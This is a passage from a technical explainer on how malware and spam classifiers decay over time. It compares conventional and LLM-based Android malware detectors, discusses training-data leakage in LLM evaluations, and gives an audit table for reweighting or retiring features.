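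*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) had more success by adding a weighting step during fine-tuning, which improved most of the methods it was combined with. This result is only for the yearbook photographs, one of the benchmark's datasets.

The gain has been clearer in malware detection. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, treated each month of 2014 as a separate period and tested the resulting detector on Android apps from 2015 to 2025. Compared with ordinary training of the same neural network, their method raised the area under time for F1 from 0.859 to 0.928 in 2015, but only from 0.616 to 0.654 in 2025. The method slowed the decay but did not stop it. In the same tests, the weight-limited classifier of Angioni and colleagues again started below the ordinary version and finished above it.

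Stable features can also reduce the need for retraining. In a simulation covering 2015 to 2021, Zheng and colleagues updated a detector with 100 newly labelled apps whenever its monthly F1 fell below 0.90. An existing continual-learning method needed 65 updates, and adding Zheng and colleagues' training method cut this to 38. The researchers point out that the simulation decided when to update using true labels for every month, which real operators don't have.

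Zheng and colleagues do not study deliberate evasion. They report that their detector relies on signals such as notices that the user has installed an app. Angioni and colleagues had found that a signal of this kind was becoming rarer in malware in 2014. These findings could both be right, because a signal can become rarer and keep its likelihood ratio. But an attacker who stopped using the signal would still get past the detector more often.

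### Asking a language model what an app does

Some recent detectors give an LLM evidence about an app and ask it to work out whether the app's behaviour is malicious, instead of learning cues from old malware. The hope is that aims such as extortion change more slowly than the code that carries them out.

*Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) runs each app for two minutes on a simulated phone and records its screens, its responses to taps, and its calls to system functions. Three LLM agents each examine one kind of evidence, and a fourth gives the verdict. *MARD*, published four months earlier by much the same team, analyses apps without running them. One agent checks whether an app's permissions fit its stated purpose, a second uses program-analysis tools to trace suspicious function calls, and a third gives the verdict.

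On apps from 2017 to 2021, Moirae's yearly accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. Over the same period, the accuracy of CL-Malware, a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.46% to 61.50%. MARD's F1 stayed above 84% in all five years.

However, the comparison is not time-ordered, because the conventional detectors were trained only on apps up to 2016, while the LLMs were trained on text written well after 2021. MARD's final verdicts come from Gemini 3 Pro, and *Trident* (2026), a study of another LLM-based malware detector, gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for that series. The LLMs' training data could therefore include security reports about the malware families in the test. Neither Moirae nor MARD addresses this problem, so their results don't establish that reasoning about behaviour becomes obsolete more slowly than learned cues.

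Searching an LLM's training text for the test apps would not be enough to rule out leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that knowledge of later events can affect a model's answers indirectly, and that the usual contamination tests largely miss this effect.

A better check is to use malware that appeared after the LLM's training ended. *Trident* did this with nearly 5,000 Windows programs first seen in 2026, and its detection rules performed about as well as on older data. This is some evidence that an LLM can help without having read about the test samples. But the system derived its rules from 4,307 of the new programs and tested them on the other 589, so the experiment did not measure how the rules age. The new test set also contained only malware, so it couldn't show whether false alarms had increased.

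Moirae's lead over CL-Malware is also smaller than the difference in their accuracy. Over the whole period, Moirae had higher accuracy (89.2% against 84.9%) but lower F1 (79.6 against 85.1). The published precision and recall imply that about 25% of the apps in Moirae's test were malware, compared with about 50% in CL-Malware's. If Moirae kept the same error rates on an equal mix of malware and benign apps, its accuracy and F1 would both be about 87, roughly two points above CL-Malware's.

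The baseline's yearly decline is also uncertain. CL-Malware's accuracy in 2021 is 61.50% in Moirae's comparison but 71.43% in MARD's. CL-Malware's designers also meant it to keep learning from newly labelled apps, but in Moirae's comparison it was trained only on apps up to 2016.

Moirae's recall fell to about 77% in 2021, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to malicious behaviour that did not occur during the two-minute run. Malware writers could easily exploit this by making an app wait longer before it does anything harmful. MARD avoids that problem but performs poorly on apps whose code is hidden or downloaded later. It costs just under $0.10 per app, so screening 100,000 apps a day would cost nearly $10,000 a day. An operator could save money by using it only for apps that a cheaper detector cannot classify reliably.

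LLMs can also rely on proxies. One example is a mismatch between an app's purpose and its permissions, which is a useful cue only while legitimate apps rarely show it. If legitimate apps began to request more permissions, the cue would weaken, and the operator would have no separate weight for that cue to inspect. An LLM-based detector still needs regular testing on a labelled random sample.

### Matching the response to the audit

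Before changing any weights, the operator should check whether the feature still measures the same thing. If the hospital's heart-rate code has changed or a database join has failed, the right response is to repair the feature. Otherwise, the audit's confidence interval and the test alongside other features point to one of four actions:

| Audit result | Action |
|---|---|
| The interval contains the weight in use, and the feature still improves predictions | Keep it |
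| The interval excludes the weight in use, but the feature still improves predictions | Reweight it by retraining |
| The interval lies within 0.23 of zero, and the feature doesn't help in combination with others | Retire it but go on measuring it |
| The feature has failed, and the classifier misses too many targets or raises too many false alarms without it | Replace it |

These limits apply to classifiers with evidence weights. For an SVM or a neural network, the operator can instead compare predictions with and without the feature. If the interval is too wide to fit any row, the operator needs more labels before retiring the feature.

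The audit of the invented word's second period ruled out the stored weight, but the interval was too wide to justify retiring the word. A weight of about 0.7 is reasonable while the operator collects more labels.

In the third period, retraining would give the word a weight of −1.39, but spammers could then add it to their messages to lower their scores, as the simulated spammers of Dalvi and colleagues did. A weight of zero is safer for a cue that is so easy to add.

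A retired feature no longer affects the score, but the operator keeps counting it in each new audit sample. This takes little extra work, because those items already have labels. If the tactic returns and the interval no longer includes zero, the feature can go back into training.

A replacement feature should be hard for opponents to fake, and it must perform well on items newer than its training data, which for an LLM includes the text it was trained on. If the operator does anything other than keep the failed feature, they should then test the whole classifier on a fresh random sample, because the other weights may also have changed.
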